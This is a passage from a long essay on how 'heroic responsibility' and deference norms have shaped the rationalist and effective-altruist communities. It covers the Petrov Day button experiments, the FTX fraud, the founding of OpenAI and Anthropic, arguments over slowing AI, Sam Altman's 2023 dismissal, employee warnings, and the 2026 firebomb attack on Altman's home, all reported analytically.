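In 2021 LessWrong and the EA Forum each gave 100 of their users codes that could take down the other site's front page. Users of the attacked site would then have had a short time to retaliate. Nobody pressed the button, but people objected that the organisers had enrolled them in a ritual without asking, and that anyone who pressed it risked their reputation with potential employers. That risk could explain why nobody pressed it just as well as devotion to Petrov could.

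The 2022 version removed that pressure. Users could press the button anonymously, and the organisers opened it to people with less and less standing on the site as the day went on. Somebody took the front page down before the day ended.

After that the organisers moved away from the button. In 2023 they asked users which virtue the day should celebrate, with options that included resisting social pressure and avoiding actions that might destroy civilisation. They then offered some voters a chance to make the choice alone. In 2024 they ran a war game for volunteers, in which players cast as Petrov relayed unreliable warnings and the generals of two imaginary countries could fire on each other, though none did.

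The early years illustrate how, under the curse, a community of almost entirely trustworthy people can be unsafe if each of them can act alone. Between 2019 and 2021, the organisers handed out 595 codes and one person used his. If every holder had that same small chance of entering a code, about one in 600, a group of 270 would still lose its front page more than a third of the time.

But Leong was trying to keep the site up by following instructions in a message he believed came from someone in charge, so he wasn't an optimist who overrated the benefits of taking it down. If anything, he deferred too much, whereas Petrov is famous for doubting an official warning. The experiments are also very weak evidence of how people would behave if the stakes were real, since the worst outcome was that some people couldn't read the front page of a blog for a day. The arguments afterwards may be more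 useful evidence. After several years of celebrating Petrov, the community still hadn't agreed whether to admire him for his restraint or for thinking for himself.

### FTX

The collapse of FTX is the worst known harm done by anyone closely tied to effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, an exchange that held its customers' money, and also controlled the trading firm Alameda Research. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* recounts that three of his closest deputies pleaded guilty and testified that he had told them to use customers' deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda. FTX failed in November 2022, when it couldn't return customers' money.

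A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan found that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, and that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied under oath, according to AP (2026). Kaplan gave him no credit for the possibility that some of the victims would get money back.

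Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing that Kaplan had stopped him from showing the jury why he believed FTX could cover its customers' withdrawals. On 12 June 2026, three appeal judges unanimously rejected this argument. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, they held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it later. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that they also upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion. He has asked President Trump for a pardon, but the White House has publicly declined to give one. The conviction still stood on 4 August, when ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) again reported that the appeals court had upheld it.

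Many people read Bankman-Fried's story as a warning about what happens when somebody decides to save the world and stops accepting limits, and some of his own statements support that reading. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the one we have. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would take it repeatedly. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so ten in a row raise it by about 22%, but the chance of surviving all ten is about one in 800. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he had said similar things to her, and that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted his moral views.

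It is less clear that these ideas caused the fraud. The appeal judges wrote that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments, and called FTX his "personal piggy bank". Kaplan said he knew that what he was doing was wrong and "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". People have stolen from their customers for centuries without a theory of expected value. His philosophy may have helped him excuse the theft, or he may have used it mainly to impress others. He also failed to live up to heroic responsibility as Harry defined it. He was responsible for what happened to the money that millions of people had trusted him with, and he hid that he was failing to keep it safe.

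Others think the main failure lay with the people who trusted Bankman-Fried. Many of Alameda's staff, including one of its founders, quit in early 2018, partly because they considered him dishonest and careless with risk. *TIME* reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned leading effective altruists over the next year or so, including the philosopher William MacAskill, who had first encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away. MacAskill later became an adviser to the Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried and his colleagues gave money to the movement. After the article, EA Forum members argued about what people had said in one of these conversations and whether some of the former staff were reliable.

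The warnings were about Alameda, before FTX existed, and there is no sign that anyone reported the theft of customers' deposits. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several of the movement's main groups, found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. So the people who were warned had heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, not that he was committing a crime, and they later let him become one of the movement's main funders and its most famous member.

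Trust in Bankman-Fried also extended well beyond effective altruism. Professional investors, who had strong reason to look for problems, lost the $1.7 billion they put in. A modest person who wondered whether FTX was sound might have reasoned that someone with money at stake would have found any serious problem. This is the same argument as the one about the $20 bill on the station floor, and it would have misled her. Many of the investors probably took reassurance from one another, as when nine judges copy the first. Anyone who had heard the warnings could suppose that auditors and regulators were handling them, much as the students could suppose that another listener had already gone for help.

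Both readings can be true, since one man's rash act lasted as long as it did partly because many others didn't question him. But people who blame only his appetite for risk will want effective altruists to follow fixed rules and distrust grand plans. If they blame only deference, they will want more people to be willing to question an admired donor directly, even when it isn't their job. kuhanj is right that such omissions are hard to see. Prosecutors charged the people who moved the money, but there is no record of the questions others didn't ask.

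People in the movement could have responded to the 2018 warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried without doing anything drastic. The warnings gave those who later took his money a reason to ask who controlled his companies' accounts, whether FTX had a proper board, and why half of an earlier team had left. They might not have uncovered the fraud, since he was lying to people with far better access, but they could have turned down the money until they had good answers and told others why.

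## How the two norms have shaped work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk have often faced harder choices than those who took Sam Bankman-Fried's money, because both acting and holding back could do lasting harm. Some founded companies to build the technology they feared, and others kept quiet about stopping it. A board dismissed a chief executive almost without warning, and employees have criticised their own employers in public. These people seldom used the phrase "heroic responsibility" to explain their actions, so linking those actions to either norm usually takes some guesswork.

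### Founding the laboratories

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit.

Like Harry, Altman saw a danger coming, didn't trust the people in charge of it, and decided to take it on himself. But he also testified that OpenAI's founders didn't want any one person in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match a human in any subject (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He was testifying in a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, which accused Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit mission and went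 to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

OpenAI's founders fell out over who would control it. They had decided they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted to control it, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk promised to reduce his control over time, but Altman didn't believe him, because he had seen how rarely the leaders of successful start-ups give up power. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes what Altman called a "hair-raising moment", when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children.

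Musk told the story the other way round. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he described himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports his testimony that he had brought the money, connections and vision for a public-spirited organisation, which Altman and Brockman then took for their own benefit. Each man claimed to be protecting the world's interest in AI from the other. Both were parties to a lawsuit over as much as $150 billion, so the email from 2015 is probably better evidence of what they thought then.

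Seven former senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company argues publicly, much as Altman did in 2015, that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Neither group of founders needed outside permission, which makes their decision a good candidate for the unilateralist's curse. Once a laboratory exists, its investors, staff and customers make it very hard to close. Its existence also strengthens the next group's argument for starting one, because they can truthfully say that others are already racing.

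### Wei Dai's request for a post-mortem

Wei Dai had found it absurd that every unsolved problem should be his job. He later raised a more serious objection on LessWrong, where he suggested that heroic responsibility, or an equivalent norm that people had reached without reading Yudkowsky, might be contributing to the AI race. In his view, several laboratories were forcing the AI transition on humanity without its consent, and the people running each one thought or said they were saving the world.

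A reader defended heroic responsibility by saying that these people had misapplied it. Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky, who wrote Harry's speech, was also the original proponent of building a friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe. If even Yudkowsky had misapplied the idea, Wei Dai argued, someone should hold a post-mortem to learn how others could avoid doing the same. Wei Dai guessed that the drive for power is so deep-seated that warning people about it doesn't help much, and that it would be better not to spread an idea they will predictably use to justify grabbing power.

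The same reader thought most of the laboratories' leaders wanted global influence, which the reader distinguished from taking responsibility for the world. In this view, someone who feels responsible keeps working on a problem after most people would have given up, and will sacrifice power for ethical reasons. People who mainly want power will work on any problem that brings rewards, so they change causes when the fashion changes. The reader added that many people stand to gain by manipulating a man with a billion dollars, since he could spend it on anything, whereas an officer like Petrov faces much less of that pressure because he has power over only one narrow question.

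These tests are sensible but hard to apply from outside. Few founders turn down a fortune, and one who accepts it can say that the mission needs the money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He also said that a saint would find it very hard to get there.

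Another participant suggested keeping heroic responsibility but avoiding anything that some notable group would consider very harmful. Wei Dai answered that nobody had tried this. He argued that boards, courts and informed consent already limit the damage that biased people can do, and that heroic responsibility weakens these institutions by implying that you may ignore a board if that is what the job takes. The participant doubted that the institutions were making much difference.

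Nobody in the thread showed that any founder had acted because of Harry's speech, and one contributor doubted that the laboratories' leaders would recognise themselves in it. There is better evidence that warnings about AI prompted founders to act. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger of human extinction to a wide audience, partly motivated OpenAI's founding. A rationalist reviewing his community's record listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the things it had definitely caused to exist, but couldn't tell whether they had done more good than harm.

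### Keeping quiet about slowing down

If a warning could help to start a laboratory, further warnings might lead to others. Transformer describes how AI safety researchers worked for years through closed meetings and long technical posts, partly to keep public attention from setting off a race.

Katja Grace, who had earlier revived the distinction between impressions and beliefs, thought this reticence had gone too far. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she writes that the people around her had dismissed the idea of slowing AI almost without discussing it. By her account, they had been willing to spend more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI. Even when that proved difficult, they thought it delusional to try to get large numbers of people to agree not to build a dangerous one.

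She had spent months collecting their reasons. Some thought campaigners would slow only the careful American companies, letting careless or foreign ones win. Others thought pushing for a slowdown would mean "defecting" against AI researchers, many of whom were their friends and might take safety less seriously if they felt betrayed. She also noticed that the phrase "slowing down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they stopped thinking about it as quickly as they could.

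The worry about betraying AI researchers is a deference norm, similar to Schubert and Cotton-Barratt's advice that effective altruists be considerate. Grace replied that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful takes away nothing they are entitled to. Many of them were also worried about the danger, and the median researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5–10%. If people actually feared that companies would retaliate, she wanted them to say "we might get punished" and stop calling it defection.

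She also criticised them for thinking only about what "we" should do, where "we" meant the AI safety community or the United States. In effect, her colleagues had consulted one another and left out billions of other people who had an interest in the answer and could campaign for a slowdown without betraying any friendship.

### When racing makes sense

Founders of AI laboratories and opponents of a slowdown both tend to say that someone else will build the technology anyway. Grace uses simple games to test whether this is a good reason to join in. Two sides each decide whether to build, and a side that builds spends 1 unit. If only one side builds and the world survives, that side takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. But building may also destroy everything, and then each side loses 10 units plus whatever it spent.

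| Chance that building destroys everything | If the other side holds off | If the other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Build: +9. Hold off: 0 | Build: −1. Hold off: −10 |
| 50% | Build: −1. Hold off: 0 | Build: −6. Hold off: −10 |
| 100% | Build: −11. Hold off: 0 | Build: −11. Hold off: −10 |

With no danger of destruction, this is an ordinary arms race, and each side should build regardless of what the other does. With these payoffs, that holds until the chance of destruction passes 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each side does best by copying the other, so both could settle on racing or on restraint. Above 90%, each side should hold off even if its rival is building.

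Grace made up the payoffs, and she stresses that different payoffs would change the thresholds. In the game, losing to a rival is also as bad as the destruction of everything, which makes racing look better than it would to someone who would rather lose than die. Even so, a founder who says "they will build it anyway" has a good reason only if the danger is low enough, and people who start laboratories because they fear AI are unlikely to think it is very low.

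In a more detailed model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of any safety work also helps the rival. Grace describes a case that seems to clearly favor racing, where unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed and would make somewhat worse use of victory. The best choice in the model is still to put all effort into safety, even though this guarantees losing the race, because it makes the rival's victory much safer. She doesn't think much of her own models, but thinks they are better than the intuitions that lead people to race.

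### How much the silence was deference

Grace admits that she sees only one corner of a large community, but others report something similar. Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign for the group ControlAI to tell politicians about extinction risk, says in a description of *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most AI policy organisations care too much about looking respectable. He thinks most politicians have never heard the argument. Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, found it easier to criticise the laboratories after spending time in London and Washington among people with fewer ties to them. The dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* adds that when some people don't state their full beliefs, it becomes harder for everyone else to be honest.

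One rationalist described spending several years recruiting for a secret research programme without knowing the most basic facts about it, because he trusted a colleague who trusted Yudkowsky. He said he had also been ready for a heroic story about saving the world, and these people were sincerely offering him one. His account suggests that the two norms can reinforce each other, and that a person may feel responsible for the whole future while letting somebody else decide what to do about it.

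All these people were criticising the silence, so they had reason to call it timid. Some who kept quiet gave reasons that had little to do with deference. One had been pessimistic about policy work between about 2018 and 2021 because he knew of no policy that would help. Another feared that seeking political influence would tempt campaigners to exaggerate and lie. That is an argument from corrupted hardware, and it would apply even if every colleague had encouraged them to speak.

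### Speaking up in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and Musk started a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

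Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter. A week later he wrote in *TIME* that he respected those who had, but that it understated the danger and asked for too little. His article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a system, to be lowered as training methods improved. He also wanted countries to enforce the ban with airstrikes on data centres if necessary, and that passage got most of the attention.

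A year earlier he had argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This is consistent with the article, in which he proposed that everybody hold back, not just a few companies. But he had also worried that spreading fear would alienate the leading laboratories, and in 2023 he accepted that risk.

He couldn't take the article back, and people who shared his old worry might fairly have wanted a say. Still, publishing it was much less drastic than founding a laboratory, because an article leaves the decision with governments and voters. They can read the argument and reject it, as they could with Morel's figures on the Congo.

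In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The laboratories hadn't turned against people who talked about extinction, which is some evidence that Grace's friends had worried too much about alienating them, though the statement didn't commit its signatories to any action.

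Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring to campaign for an international pause. Protests for a pause have stayed small. According to Transformer, a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The marchers asked chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did. In the middle row of Grace's game, such a promise could move both sides from racing to restraint, and a company that makes it loses nothing if its rivals refuse.

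It remains unclear how much harm the earlier silence did. Some people in the field think that governments would have ignored a campaign before they had seen ChatGPT, in which case the silence did little harm. But Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, thinks early AI safety researchers made a clear mistake by not stressing that they might be unable to solve alignment in time without a long pause. Some have since changed their minds, but he thinks they will be partly responsible when others repeat the mistake, because they have not publicly acknowledged it.

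### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four had left the board.

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had the legal power to remove its chief executive. The directors were supposed to put the mission of safe and beneficial AI ahead of profit, so judging the chief executive was part of their job. They acted by majority vote, and only they were entitled to make the decision. This makes the case very different from a leak, and the usual warning about the unilateralist's curse applies only weakly.

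Helen Toner, who voted as a director to dismiss Altman, testified in 2026 that the dismissal began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. She attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, not to any single cause. In recorded evidence, another former director described a "toxic culture of lying", according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Altman told the court that he considered himself honest and trustworthy and disagreed with testimony to the contrary.

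The directors mostly appealed to their duty to oversee Altman. None of this testimony mentions heroic responsibility, though Sutskever did go well beyond a chief scientist's ordinary job. He spent months gathering evidence and, at the request of one or more other directors, turned it into a 52-page memo. He sent it to the three directors who didn't work at the company. He thought they should dismiss Altman.

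Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he didn't send it to Altman. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The researcher who is considering leaking her company's test results has the same problem. The directors told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, that they were firing Altman only minutes before they told the public, and they didn't consult the staff.

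Secrecy also kept them from checking the evidence. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Altman had left the start-up investor Y Combinator because of similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, but he never asked that executive. He also passed on a claim about Brockman's departure from a previous employer without asking Brockman. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks secondhand knowledge is useful mainly as a reason to investigate further.

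The memo contained dozens of separate items, many of which depended on the same witness. This is a milder form of the problem of nine judges copying the first, because the directors also had experience of their own. Toner has said the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about that release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

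If the directors had consulted more widely, they might have learned that someone could distrust Altman and still want him to stay, as Murati did. She pressed the board for a fuller justification because she feared that the company would fall apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed and hadn't been worried about his own shares. Other employees may have been worried about theirs, since they were about to sell some at a high price, so the letter isn't a reliable measure of what they thought about Altman's honesty.

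During those days the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply follows from taking the mission seriously, though many people found it shocking. A charity whose purpose is to make AI safe should be prepared to close if its work is making AI more dangerous. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he was sure this was not such a case.

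During the crisis, a LessWrong commenter estimated a 20–25% chance that effective altruists on the board were trying to gain power, perhaps to bring about a merger with Anthropic. The two companies did discuss a merger, but after the dismissal. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea. According to Toner, the process started with Sutskever, who had no ties to effective altruism, and her account fits his own account of the memo. The suspicion therefore looks weaker now than it did then.

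OpenAI's next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. At the trial, witnesses blamed bad legal advice, but Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

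The trial didn't settle who was right about Altman. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026) because he had sued too late, according to *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026).

Wei Dai thought heroic responsibility seemed to justify Altman in fighting the board, or even oblige him to, if he believed it was obstructing his mission. Someone replied that any founder would fight to keep his job and that this needs no special theory, which seems right. It is also hard to say whether the directors would have done better with more heroic responsibility or more deference. With either, they would have learned of Murati's doubts before the vote, because a director determined to secure the outcome would have asked what the staff would do on Monday morning, and one who valued other people's judgement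 would have asked the staff's leaders. Asking risked alerting Altman before the vote, and the directors may have been right about what he would then have done.

### Warnings from employees

Employees who disagree with an AI laboratory can't vote out its chief executive, and for years some couldn't safely criticise it either. In 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, had refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the reports, OpenAI apologised and released people from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

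In *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Habryka said he was confident from private information that Anthropic had also offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had included such terms in some severance agreements and was removing them. These agreements matter because insiders' silence is weak evidence of safety when they have been paid to say nothing.

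In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom signed anonymously, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to support open criticism by staff, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. They accepted that employees should use an anonymous channel first if a good one existed.

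This gives the researcher with the alarming test results a series of people to tell before she goes to the newspaper. She is still responsible for the outcome, but someone with no stake in the release can check whether she has misread the results. It resembles the advice to report the fire door, check on it and then go to the head teacher. In 2025, California gave some AI employees legal protection for reporting catastrophic risks. Many people had pushed for that law, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

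Two years after that letter, in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed another, called "Pacing the Frontier". On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic by himself. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a long and hostile history of the rationalist community, describes his resignation. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives large models most of their abilities. In his farewell note, he warned that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added that this was "not a marketing stunt". He gave up his shares in the company by leaving two months before they vested.

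The note drew more than a hundred million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote within hours that Coxon was right about what his colleagues believe. He put the odds that AI would kill everyone within ten years at somewhat above one in ten. More than two dozen members of Congress said something needed to be done. Musk called the affair a "psy-op".

Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere people are often wrong. An example with invented numbers shows why outsiders can learn so little from one warning. Suppose 10,000 people work at AI laboratories, and that if the work were safe, 1% of them would still become convinced, independently, that it was a catastrophe. About 100 people would then be wrongly alarmed, and at least one of them would almost certainly resign,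 so outsiders would see a resignation whether or not the danger was real. But it would be almost impossible for 1,100 employees to be alarmed without a common cause.

Real employees aren't independent, and many will sign a letter because people they admire have signed it, so 1,100 signatures represent fewer than 1,100 independent opinions. The wording also has to be acceptable to everyone who signs, so it is usually weaker than what the most worried signatories believe. But a company can't easily punish a thousand people, and an employee who sees colleagues' names on the list no longer has to wonder whether someone else is already dealing with the problem, as the students in the intercom experiment did.

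Coxon's note reached far more people than most joint letters do, and it could be blunter because nobody else had to agree to the wording. Acting alone was also less dangerous than it can be, because he published his opinion of what his colleagues believed and, so far as is known, no test results or model secrets. If he had misjudged their beliefs, they could have quickly corrected him. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, instead confirmed his account.

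## Whether heroic responsibility leads to violence

Jacob Coxon believed that AI might kill everyone within a few years, and he responded by resigning and publishing a note. Critics of the AI safety movement worry that an angrier or less stable person would respond differently. They think that if enough people hear that extinction is near, some will become violent. Harry's speech to Hermione could make this more likely. Frightened people can usually tell themselves that they have signed the petition and written to their representative, and that the rest is up to others. Harry says that this is no excuse while the danger remains.

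The charge is plausible, partly because it doesn't require many people to react badly. Suppose 100,000 people accept both ideas, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of attacking somebody (the numbers are invented). The chance of at least one attack is then 63%, though nearly all of these people are harmless. Someone who thinks violence is justified can act alone, even if all the others are certain it is wrong.

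### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. Soon after 5 a.m., police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI affidavit supporting the federal charges, alleges that he threw the firebomb, then went to the headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him.

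The FBI believes he wrote all three parts of the document. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman to redeem himself if he survived.

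According to the SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. The two attempted murder counts concern Altman and a security guard. He also faces state charges of arson, attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and several offences involving the firebomb. If convicted, he could face 19 years to life in prison.

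Federal prosecutors separately charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The second charge refers to the firebomb, because the federal definition of a firearm includes incendiary devices. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the chief federal prosecutor for the area says he will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

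Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and said prosecutors were exploiting a vulnerable young man's mental illness to please a billionaire (Rodriguez, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). She also said he is autistic. The district attorney replied that she would have brought the same charges whoever the victim was. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems (WTOP News, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

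At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of a trial. Ward said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, but that the defence wasn't seeking diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet ruled on whether he did what prosecutors allege.

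Police also looked into whether Moreno-Gama had help. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Nobody has reported a link between Moreno-Gama and a gunfire incident after his arrest.

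Prosecutors stress his planning and the defence stresses his illness, but both could be right, because a person in psychosis can still make plans, such as booking a hotel and writing a list. Such a person may also have learned from other people what to fear.

### What he had told other people

Moreno-Gama joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, about two years before the attack. He posted 34 messages there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he had no role in the group, joined no campaigns and attended no events.

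On 3 December 2025 he wrote there that midnight was close and that it was "time to actually act". A moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence, according to The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI gives a milder account, saying that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, but that its moderators found one ambiguous and warned him as a precaution. The group banned him only after the attack.

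He also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that protests outside AI companies' offices. He introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that he received a firm yes and then stopped posting, several months before the attack. Reporters from Longview Investigations, working on an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, noticed his question and messaged him to ask what he meant. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare outside a Manhattan hotel.

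So two groups that share his fear of AI had told him that they wouldn't tolerate talk of violence. Moderators of a public forum can usually do little more than that, though a friend or colleague could have done much more. His question to Stop AI was about the forum's rules, so a moderator could answer it without learning why he asked or what he intended. No report mentions him asking anyone whether an attack would be right or would help. Advice to consult your peers is of little use to someone who has no real peers, only strangers on a server where he posts every few weeks.

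His essays come closer to the heroic ideal. He published six long posts on Substack between January and March 2026. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he wrote that a few insecure men at the top had decided to build dangerous AI, and asked whether everyone else should lie back and let it happen. He then described two archetypes: the Martyr, who is willing to die for ideas, and the Warrior, who is also willing to kill for them. He asked readers to follow the spirit of both, for the sake of people who had no chance of defending themselves.

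That essay does show some heroic responsibility. He treats humanity's survival as his responsibility, although nobody assigned it to him, and he refuses to leave it to the people in charge. But the passages that The Decoder and the FBI quote don't mention Harry's speech or use its vocabulary. He named the Warrior, the Martyr and Mangione as his models. His Discord name, "Butlerian Jihadist", came from the *Dune* novels, in which humanity destroys its thinking machines. People told admiring stories about killing and dying for a cause long before LessWrong existed, so he had many to draw on.

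### Stop AI's missing co-founder

Moreno-Gama was on the edge of the movement against AI, but Sam Kirchner had helped lead part of it. He and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 after belonging to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, says she threw them out because they wanted to commit civil disobedience (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Both men protested against OpenAI, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

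In November 2025 Kirchner, who was 27, reportedly suggested during an internal dispute that the group abandon nonviolence, and allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of its leaders. He then disappeared. Callers told the police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco to "murder people", and OpenAI told its staff there to shelter in place. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case five months later.

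Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always kept to nonviolent activism. After the attack on Altman's home, one of its five co-leaders, Valerie Sizemore, said that some members were anxious about being associated with it. She thought the group's nonviolent organising had become more important because it gives people an alternative to violence.

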